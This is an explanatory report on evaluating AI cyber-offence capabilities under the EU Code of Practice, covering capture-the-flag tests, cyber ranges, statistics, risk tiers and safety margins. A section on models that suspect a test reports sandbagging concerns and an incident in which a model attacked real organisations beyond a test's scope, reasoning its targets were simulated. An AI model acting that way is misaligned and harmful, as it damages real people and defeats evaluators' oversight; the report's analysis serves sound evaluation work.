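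In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute warned that even these tasks test specific skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. A provider that relied only on such tasks could overestimate a model that loses track of long operations. But a model that fails expert tasks might still be dangerous, because many victims have poor defences.

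Tests of vulnerability discovery are more realistic, since testers can point the model at software in everyday use. The results are hard to judge, however, because experts have to confirm that each reported flaw is real and useful to an attacker. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found that its ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The Code's definition of cyber offence mentions both vulnerability discovery and exploit generation, and this review suggests that a score on one is a poor substitute for a score on the other.

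Studies that compare people working with and without the model come closest to measuring whether it lowers barriers to entry, but they need many participants to detect small effects. In the invented hospital example, the model raised the success rate of attacks from 5% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need more than 1,000 people in each group. If the model raised success from 5% to 25%, about 50 people per group would be enough. Studies of realistic size can therefore detect a large benefit to beginners, but finding no significant effect doesn't rule out a moderate one. Researchers can learn more from a small study by measuring how many steps each participant completes as well as whether the whole attack works.

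### What public benchmarks cover

Developers routinely publish scores on public benchmarks and might use them as evidence under the Code. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well such benchmarks match the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. They had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into the Code's categories, after checking the method against 597 human-labelled questions.

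On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The remaining 7% or so covered everything else on the Code's list, including offensive cyber capabilities. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of this result. Prandi and colleagues wanted widely used tests and selected general ones, such as MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that supplied 115,700 of the total. They left out coding benchmarks, and none of the six was designed to test hacking. The study therefore shows that a provider can't rely on the usual table of general scores as evidence about cyber-attacks. It doesn't show that cyber benchmarks are lacking. Cybench and BountyBench exist, and Murray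 and colleagues used them for their risk estimates.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public tool around the Code's four named risks and tested 18 models using 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. The score excludes the original items because models may have memorised them. Instead, the tool rewords each item in four ways and also places it in a simulated work setting with documents, a conversation history and pressure to finish a task. Users can view the average score or a worst-case score based on the lowest result for each item. The models' worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than their average scores.

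The cyber part of this tool measures whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they could carry out an attack. Higher scores mean safer responses. Anthropic's models scored highest, at 73.3 out of 100, and Mistral's lowest, at 10.2, although Anthropic also makes some of the models most capable of hacking. A model could score 100 by refusing every request and still be very dangerous if an attacker removed its refusals. The score is therefore almost irrelevant to an argument that a model can't carry out attacks, though it may help a provider that relies on safeguards.

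Users can add ability to the score with a slider, which applies the formula

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a measure of general capability and w is the weight on capability. Take two invented models, one with s = 80 and c = 60, the other with s = 60 and c = 20. At w = 0 the stronger model leads by 80 to 60. At w = 0.5 it trails by 57 to 69, because its greater ability now counts against it. The capability measure is an index of general intelligence, so even this version says little about hacking in particular.

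In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the displayed score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it doesn't represent. A regulator who sees a grade of "B" for cyber offence could easily misunderstand what it leaves out. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study published by the European Commission, proposes using capability triggers together with safety benchmarks. This is better than a single grade, provided the two results aren't combined into one number.

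### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Cyber ranges have produced the most informative public results on whether models can carry out a whole attack. The AI Security Institute built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a model attempts a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so the test may have understated what an attacker using more tokens could achieve.

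Only a month later, a newer version of the same model did better. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) cites the institute's finding that the model solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The institute needed harder tests because the latest models had, as The Decoder put it, saturated the existing ones.

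The AI Security Institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes results on the hardest, Zero Energy. This range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no way in, so the models had to find their own.

| Range | Date of result | Model | Full takeovers |
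|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

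EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test had important limits. No security team was watching the network, the models ran without their cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended.

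Switching off the safeguards was correct for a test of ability and is in line with Appendix 3.4, but it means the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. The missing defenders and the extra access made the attack easier, so a company with an alert security team might well stop a model that succeeded here. The setup error is more troublesome, because without a corrected rerun nobody can tell how many of the 23 successes depended on it.

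Failure on an unrealistically easy range is stronger evidence of inability than failure on a realistic one. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network even with no defenders present, and it is less likely to succeed against a defended network. A provider that wants to argue inability should therefore prefer a range that is a little too easy. If its model succeeds, the provider can't dismiss the result merely because the test was unrealistic. It would have to add defenders, correct the starting access and test again.

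The National Cyber Security Centre responded before any such rerun, saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). This is reasonable for defenders, who lose little by preparing for an attack that turns out to be harder than it looked.

The December result is also relevant to beginners, although the test included no human participants. Both Astra models worked without human help, so a person using one would need little hacking skill. That person would still need a version without safeguards, software to run it as an agent and a way into the target network.

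### What zero successes can prove

Suppose that a model attempts a range several times and always fails. Its true chance of success might be zero, but it might also be small enough for a few failures in a row to be unsurprising. If the chance per attempt is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

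If a model fails all 10 of 10 runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%. If it fails all 60 of 60, the bound is 4.9%. An attacker rarely has to stop after one try, and the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate per try. For p = 4.9% and k = 20, this is about 63%.

| Runs, all failed | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of success in 20 tries at that bound | Cost at $168 per run |
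|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% | about $1,700 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% | about $10,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 18% | about $50,000 |
| 1,170 | 0.26% | 5% | about $197,000 |

Twenty tries at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost $3,360, which a criminal group could easily afford. The costs in the last column are only a rough guide, since they come from successful runs of one model on one range, and a failing run may continue until it has used its whole budget. Even so, a large developer can easily afford 60 runs, and ten runs would be hard to defend as the main evidence for an important safety claim.

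The bounds show how much danger the test has failed to rule out, and are not estimates of the true success rate. After 60 failures, a rate of 0.1% or exactly zero would fit the data better than 4.9%.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Against a real company, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make later ones harder. An attacker can avoid this problem by trying each of 20 companies once. The chance of at least one success then depends on how much the companies' defences differ from the test network's, and 60 runs on a single network provide little evidence about that. If a provider can do only 60 runs, ten on each of six different networks will usually be more informative than 60 on one.

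More runs can't make up for poor elicitation. If the testers' scaffolding is worse than the attackers', the model may fail a thousand times in the test and still succeed on its first real attempt. Performance on The Last Ones was still rising at 100 million tokens, so a provider should raise the token budget until the results level off before it pays for more runs.

When a model completes no attacks, partial results can still show how close it came. A model that always stops at step 5 of 32 is much further from a full takeover than one that usually reaches step 30, though both score zero. Testers can also help the model past the step where it got stuck and see whether it finishes the rest. This corresponds to an attacker who has one skill the model lacks, as the professionals in a provider's scenarios probably would.

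Small samples make successes uncertain too. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is 78%, so that result is solid for the range as the institute ran it. Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weaker evidence. If both versions had been equally good, the newer one would still have got at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The newer version's three successes on the previously unsolved Cooling Tower are better evidence of progress, and they also show how quickly a score of zero can become outdated.

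### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that the model is performing as well as it can. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Appendix 3.2 lists sandbagging as a form of deception that signatories must minimise. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

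This figure comes from tests of behaviour, not hacking, so it doesn't show that the model's cyber scores are too low. A model can also consider a possibility without acting on it. A capture-the-flag task is obviously an exercise, since the instructions mention a flag, but human contestants know this too and generally do their best. To sandbag, a model would need a reason to hide its ability and enough skill to fail convincingly.

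Given this finding, a provider can no longer argue that its model had no opportunity to sandbag because it couldn't tell a test from real use. The provider therefore needs positive evidence of effort. It could fine-tune the model on successful solutions and check whether the score rises by more than the extra training should explain, or look for odd patterns, such as failing easy tasks while solving hard ones. Reading the model's reasoning also helps if that reasoning reflects how the model reached its decisions. None of these checks is conclusive. They matter most when a provider relies on a low score alone to argue that its model lacks an ability, since a successful attack proves ability whether or not the model recognised the test.

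Suspecting a test can also make a model more aggressive. In another of the institute's cyber tests in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

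Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is right for unprompted attacks under the cyber offence risk, because an agent that wrongly believes its target is fake does just as much damage. The incident also shows that realism and safety can conflict in testing. Internet access, which was then standard in the institute's cyber tests but no longer is, made the test more like a real attack. A closed network is safer, but the provider then has to explain what the model might have done with outside tools and information.

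### Who may test from outside

Providers have an interest in finding that their own models are safe, so Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluations in addition to the provider's own. A provider is exempt if its model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. It is also exempt if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

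An external evaluator needs proper information security, significant expertise in the risk and experience with model evaluations, and must agree to protect any trade secrets it needs to access. It is entitled to adequate access, information, time and resources, under the same standards as the internal team. External evaluators need this entitlement because they have often received limited access, and a test through the public version of a model mostly measures its safeguards. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluator's test runs without permission. Otherwise the provider could collect the evaluator's secret tasks and train the next model on them.

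"Independent" means free of financial, operational and management dependence on the provider, and free of its control in reaching conclusions. The glossary doesn't specify how much a provider can pay an evaluator before the evaluator counts as financially dependent. A single payment for a test seems harmless, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from one provider has a strong reason not to upset it. A few specialised firms may do much of this work, so evaluators' financial dependence will probably be questioned often.

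The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. After a public call in June 2026, it selected 20 organisations to discuss the proposal, and experts from 19 of them attended a workshop on 15 July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports that participants supported the proposal overall but raised concerns, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change, so an evaluator's score is not yet a settled legal test.

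The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes more specific limits. Evaluation organisations should not belong to frontier AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on what they find. They could still charge an ordinary fee, which is sensible because otherwise governments or charities would have to pay for every external test.

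The letter concerns embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. For cyber offence, this access would let them see failed tests, internal versions of a model and records of how staff use it. A four-week test of a finished model is unlikely to reveal any of these. But evaluators who spend months among the developers may come to share their views. In its *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop, the European Commission asks whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period, how long a provider may delay publication, and who should grade the evaluators.

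## Setting cyber risk tiers and a safety margin

A provider can't tell from a test score alone, such as 3 network takeovers in 10 attempts, whether it may release a model. It also needs a rule for how much ability is too much. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires each signatory to write its own criteria into its Framework and defend them. The Code sets no maximum test score or acceptable amount of damage for cyber offence.

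### What Measure 4.1 requires

Signatories must divide cyber offence, like the other three named risks, into risk tiers. The tiers have to meet three conditions:

- They describe what a model can do. A signatory may add what the model tends to do, an estimate of the risk or another suitable metric.
- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The signatory must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify why using them this way keeps the risk acceptable, both for cyber offence alone and for all the model's systemic risks together. For each tier, the Framework also outlines the safeguards and security measures the signatory would need once a model reaches it.

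A model that reaches a tier can still be acceptable if it has adequate safeguards. METR's sample framework, which follows an earlier draft of the Code, calls a tier "unacceptable" if the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures. On this reading, once a model reaches a tier, its provider can no longer rely on the model's limited capabilities and has to rely on safeguards.

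Providers must describe capabilities in their tiers, but other criteria are optional and may be neglected. If tiers are based on capabilities alone, two models that are equally good at hacking fall into the same tier even if one attacks real organisations unprompted, as Claude Mythos 5 did in some test runs. A provider that counts unprompted attacks as cyber offence should therefore include the model's tendencies in at least one tier.

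Under the Code, a provider could also set its risk tiers after seeing its model's test results. A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before placing it on the market. By then it may well have finished most of the tests. Later changes require a changelog that explains how and why the Framework changed, and the AI Office gets unredacted access to each version within five business days. The AI Office can therefore compare the date of a change with the test dates, and a provider that raises a tier's threshold just after its model has reached it should expect questions.

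### From a tier to an acceptable risk

The justification has to connect the ability a tier describes to the harm that could result, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on harm, and making this connection is harder than it looks.

In the invented hospital example, suppose the provider accepts at most EUR 500 million of expected harm a year and sets its tier at models that raise the success rate of attacks from 5% to 8%. A model that leaves the success rate at 5% but increases the number of criminal groups from 40 to 120 stays below this tier, yet the expected harm is EUR 600 million a year. At a 5% success rate, expected harm reaches the limit at 100 groups. The provider therefore needs a second tier based on how much the model helps people who could not attack hospitals before.

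The limit of EUR 500 million also needs justification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This definition shows which harms OpenAI considers severe, but it doesn't set the probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Two providers could use the same definition even if one tolerated a 1% chance of such an incident each year and the other only 0.01%.

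A per-incident limit can also miss harm that accumulates across attacks. In the hospital example, about 19 attacks of EUR 50 million each add up to EUR 960 million a year, but no single attack comes close to $1 billion. OpenAI's open-ended definition doesn't exclude such a case, but it sets no figure for it. This is a weakness because the Code lists attack scaling among the routes to harm.

The duty to judge all systemic risks together is even less developed. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for both biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). These ratings can't simply be added up. OpenAI's summary has separate tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation,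 where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The summary's section on acceptance has no rule for judging the combined risk.

### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines the cyber risk levels "High" and "Critical". Its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, applies parts of that policy to legal duties in California and the EU and uses numbered tiers. Tier 3 is worded almost exactly like "Critical", and Tier 2 probably corresponds to "High".

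The last column of the table describes what OpenAI has done with models at each level, based mainly on its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The tier descriptions don't specify consequences. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

| Tier | What the model can do | Terms that need a test | What has followed |
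|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public sources, or material help with known methods in active operations | "material" | Nothing specific to this tier |
| 2 | Give small organisations substantial help, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "substantial", "reasonably hardened" | Monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol |
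| 3 | Without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits; or, given only a broad goal, plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | "many", "hardened", "novel" | For Astra, the strictest research security, monitoring of all use with tools, and stronger protections before release |

All three tiers describe capabilities, as the Code requires. Tier 2 also specifies a type of attacker, the small organisation, which makes it easier to connect to a risk scenario. None of the tiers addresses lone beginners, although they would benefit greatly from a model that needs only a broad goal.

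Tier 1 is too wide because it includes both a model that repeats published information and, in OpenAI's examples, "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". The criminal who extorted 17 organisations with an AI coding agent in 2025 might therefore have received only Tier 1 help. Because the Code's definition mentions lower barriers to entry, that case deserves more attention than a model that explains a well-known flaw.

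OpenAI calls its thresholds measurable, but this is only partly true of the published wording. Two competent testers could disagree, from the same results, about whether a model had broken into "many" systems or whether those systems were "hardened". To deal with this, OpenAI uses proxy tests and decides in advance what score suggests that a model may have reached a tier. The summary's tier table doesn't include these scores. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it. Human experts then examine the model further, and OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence.

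Measure 4.1 doesn't define "measurable". A better reading is that two qualified teams with the same evidence should usually reach the same answer, while a more lenient one requires only that some test bears on the question. A provider could meet the stricter standard by defining a tier as the ability to produce working exploits for unknown flaws in at least 10 of 25 named, fully updated products, using at most $10,000 of computing per product. These numbers are invented and a provider would have to justify them, but an outsider could check the result.

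Exact numbers also have drawbacks. Models may soon solve every task in a test, as they did with some of the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, and a provider that knows the exact limit can train a model to score just below it. One solution is to keep the tier's description unchanged, give the current test and pass mark in an annex, and record every replacement in the changelog. Expert judgement could then move a model up a tier when its score looks too low, but could not move it down.

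The summary's scope also looks narrower than the Code's. OpenAI applies it to externally deployed models, but to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. An unreleased model that is very good at hacking can therefore need a decision under the Code even if it shows no sign of circumventing oversight.

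### Thresholds at other signatories

Anthropic, Google and xAI have also accepted Measure 4.1. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of a comparison of developers' policies with the Code, lists the versions that existed in November 2025:

| Developer | Policy | Date of version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |
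| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 |

These versions predate Claude Mythos Preview, so they are a poor guide to what the companies apply in late 2026, but they show the starting point. Anthropic's cyber threshold in 2025, for example, was a list of kinds of attack. Such a list describes capabilities, but it is not measurable until the developer specifies how often the model must succeed, against what defences and with how much human help.

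The tiers that matter under the Code are those in the Framework that a signatory sends to the AI Office. The Framework can be a separate document from the company's voluntary policy, as it is at OpenAI. If a public policy lacks measurable tiers, the AI Office has reason to check the Framework, but the omission doesn't prove that the signatory has broken its commitment.

Because each signatory writes its own tiers, their labels can't be compared directly. "Critical" is OpenAI's term, and another company could give an equally capable model a milder label or place it below its first threshold. The AI Office would learn more by asking every signatory where its tiers lie on a common test, such as a cyber range run by an outside body. One company might set its highest tier at taking over an undefended network, and another at taking over a network with a security team on duty. The AI Office could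 then ask the second company why it tolerates more capability than the first.

### When a model has reached the highest tier

OpenAI's Tier 3 was still unreached when the company published it in May 2026. That changed within about three months:

- On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached "Critical". It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High".
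- On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had slowed its training of new models, partly because of Astra's abilities and partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part.
- On 1 September, OpenAI described its evaluation of Astra against the two alternative conditions for "Critical".
- On 3 September, it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach that level.
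- On 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both "Critical".

There is no public sign of a risk level above "Critical" or Tier 3. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) describes "High" as the second-highest level, below "Critical". The governance framework has no tier above Tier 3. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations for "Critical" cyber capabilities but none for any higher level.

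Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. Because Tier 3 and "Critical" have the same two conditions, a model that meets one meets the other. Based on OpenAI's public summary, the cyber offence tiers therefore no longer satisfy the Code for any of these three models. The full Framework may contain a further, unpublished tier that the AI Office would know about.

Safeguards may make OpenAI's models safe to release, as the company could argue, but they can't move a model from Tier 3 back to Tier 2. The Code allows tiers to include risk estimates as well as abilities, and OpenAI describes its system as incorporating them. But the wording of Tier 3 mentions only abilities, so a low estimate of the remaining risk can't take a model out of it.

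A tier above the current highest one would still be useful, even though OpenAI already applies its strictest measures to Astra. Cyber ability can keep growing, and measures that are adequate for Astra may not be adequate for its successor. Without a further tier, there is no predefined level of ability that marks when this has happened. OpenAI's governance framework rules out deployment if the remaining risk is too high, but that depends on a judgement about each model's safeguards. The top rating also no longer distinguishes between models, since GPT-6.2 Sol has the same rating as the two Astra models and a much more capable successor would get it too.

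The easiest remedy is to add a tier that a model could plausibly reach. A provider could technically comply with the Code by adding a tier for models that can shut down every power grid in Europe at once, but that tier would be useless because the provider would face serious problems long before a model reached it. In the Zero Energy test, both Astra models took over an undefended network, so the next tier could be taking over that network in at least half of all runs while a professional security team defends it. Another option is a tier for scale, such as successful intrusions into 50 different networks in one day, directed by one person.

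Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current version, but in November it was still using the same labels. To comply with the Code, OpenAI would also have to change the tiers in the EU Framework.

A post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the April 2025 version because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to "Critical" capabilities, and called the cyber thresholds moderately worrying. It also noted that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A badly placed cyber threshold could therefore delay protections against more than cyber-attacks. Measure 1.1 addresses the missing response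 to "Critical" capabilities by requiring the Framework to outline the necessary safeguards for every tier, including tiers no model has reached.

### The safety margin

A provider can't simply compare a test score with a tier. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that suits the risk and takes account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- **Sources of risk**, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
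- **The assessment**, for instance because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been wrong in the past.
- **Safeguards**, which attackers may circumvent or switch off.

Suppose a provider defines a tier as the ability to take over a certain cyber range in 50% of attempts, and its model succeeds in 30%. The provider estimates that better elicitation could add 15 percentage points, and it expects new tools and updates to add another 10 before the next full assessment. The total is 30 + 15 + 10 = 55%, so the model counts as having reached the tier, although it has not scored above 30% in any test. The provider must then apply the safeguards it planned for that tier or keep the model off the market.

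The result depends on how the provider combines the two allowances. Statisticians often combine independent random errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. Here that gives

√(15² + 10²) ≈ 18

and a total of 48%, just below the tier. But this method suits errors that can go either way and so partly cancel out. Poor elicitation almost always makes a score too low, and new tools rarely make a model worse. If both allowances are realistic estimates of a shift in the same direction, simple addition is correct.

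The example also treats the measured 30% as exact. If it comes from 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95% upper bound on the model's true success rate is 61%, so the model could be above the tier even before any allowance for elicitation or later gains. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the bound is about 38%. A provider can therefore justify a smaller margin by doing more runs. It should state how it has accounted for this statistical uncertainty, but it should not simply add an allowance for it to the other two, because that would assume the worst case for all three at once.

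This calculation leaves out safeguards, because the tier concerns the model's ability and the testers switched the safeguards off. Safeguards matter when the provider decides whether a model that has reached the tier is still acceptable. In the hospital example, the model adds EUR 760 million to the expected annual harm. If safeguards prevent 90% of this, EUR 76 million remains. If attackers bypass some safeguards and the rest prevent only 70%, EUR 228 million remains, three times as much. Small errors in the estimated effect of a very good safeguard therefore change the remaining risk by a large proportion, and the safety margin has to cover those errors.

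The Code doesn't specify how large a margin should be, but its reference to "historical accuracy" suggests a method. A provider can compare its own pre-release score for each of its last few models with the best score anyone later achieved with that model. If outsiders typically gained 20 points within six months, a margin of 15 points is too small. A new provider has no such record, so it would have to use published test results or choose a wider margin.

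Recent progress is a reason to avoid small allowances. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The 49-point difference shows how much added capability a provider could miss if it treated a substantial upgrade as a minor update of a model it had already assessed. It isn't the right allowance for GPT-5, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a different model and a new model needs its own assessment.

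OpenAI applies a safety margin but doesn't quantify it. According to its governance framework, it treats a one-time elicitation result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as past a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. It did this most clearly with Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI had only preliminary results, but it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security requirements to the model's research workloads. Less than four weeks later, the final rating was "Critical". Had OpenAI waited for that rating, it would have run the model under weaker protection in the meantime. In December 2025, it was already planning as though every new model could reach "High".

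The phrase "unable to rule out" needs a stated level of confidence to work as a margin under the Code. Taken literally, it applies to every model, since no number of failed attempts proves that an ability is absent. In practice, each provider decides when it has enough evidence, and a provider with poor tests might decide too early. Measure 7.2 requires details of the margin in the Model Report, so a provider should state what result would have been enough to rule the tier out. A low score on an easy cyber range might be enough if it came after extensive fine-tuning, but ten runs should not be.

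A very wide margin also has drawbacks. If nearly every model counts as having reached a tier, the provider will apply expensive safeguards where they aren't needed, and legitimate security researchers may lose access to a useful tool. Staff may also stop taking the tier seriously. For cyber offence, though, too narrow a margin is worse, because a provider can relax a restriction once better tests are available but can't recall a model after the public has downloaded its parameters. Releasing the parameters therefore calls for a wider margin than offering the model through an online service, which the provider can change or switch off.

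### Forecasting the next tier

Measure 1.1 also requires signatories to estimate in their Frameworks when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must justify it and state their assumptions and uncertainties. After releasing a model, they must use their best efforts to collect information that helps with these estimates.

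Providers need a forecast because safeguards take time to build. Suppose that in January a provider estimates a 30% chance that its model will reach the next tier by the end of March, 60% by the end of June and 90% by the end of the year. If the safeguards for that tier take six months to develop, then even if the provider starts at once, there is a 60% chance that the model will reach the tier before they are ready. To avoid this, the provider would have to delay the model or finish the safeguards faster. A forecast of "within the next few years" would be too vague for that decision. Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to act if a risk that is acceptable now will foreseeably soon become unacceptable.

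Forecasts can go out of date quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI was preparing for models at "High", its second-highest cyber level, and less than nine months later it released one at "Critical", the highest. The Code requires a review of the Framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and earlier if capabilities have changed materially or are likely to. A provider that relied on the yearly review alone could have missed the whole change from one level to the next.

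The lack of a tier above "Critical" also affects the forecast. OpenAI now has to estimate when a model will exceed Tier 3, but without a description of what lies above that tier, nobody can tell whether a model has exceeded it or check the forecast date afterwards. Adding a tier would again give OpenAI a defined threshold to forecast.

Providers have reasons to bias their forecasts, since a late date postpones spending on safeguards and an early one may impress investors. A record of past forecasts makes such bias visible. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If a model reaches the tier by the forecast date, a provider that gave this a 20% chance scores 0.64 and one that gave it 70% scores 0.09. One forecast proves little, but a provider whose models repeatedly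 reach tiers earlier than it forecast should forecast earlier dates and widen its safety margin.

The Code allows providers to draw on aggregate forecasts, surveys and estimates they have produced together, and signatories discussed joint forecasts in March 2026. Each company sees only its own unreleased models, so a pooled estimate uses more evidence and depends less on any one company's interests. Forecasters who see each other's answers may converge on the same mistake, so the companies should submit their estimates separately before discussing them. Competitors would probably want an outside body to collect the figures, since a precise forecast date can reveal when a company plans to release its next model.

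A joint forecast also needs an event that all the companies define in the same way. Their cyber tiers differ, so if six companies each forecast when they will pass their next tier, they will be forecasting six different events. They could instead forecast when any model will first take over a particular defended network for less than $1,000, and each company could then work out where that event falls in its own tiers.

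## Arguing that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous

If a model stays below the cyber tiers in its provider's Framework, the provider can try to justify releasing it with an inability argument, which relies on test results alone. Developers already used this reasoning when they tested for dangerous capabilities, but they left most of the steps unstated. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched the argument explicitly and cited earlier work by Clymer and colleagues for it. A month later, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) wrote out the steps for cyber-attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which they describe as a proof of concept.

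### Five premises

Under the Code, the argument needs five premises:

1. The risk scenarios cover the important ways in which the model could contribute to cyber offence.
2. The test tasks stand in for those scenarios, so a model that could play its part in a scenario would also succeed at the tasks.
3. The testers brought out as much ability as an attacker could.
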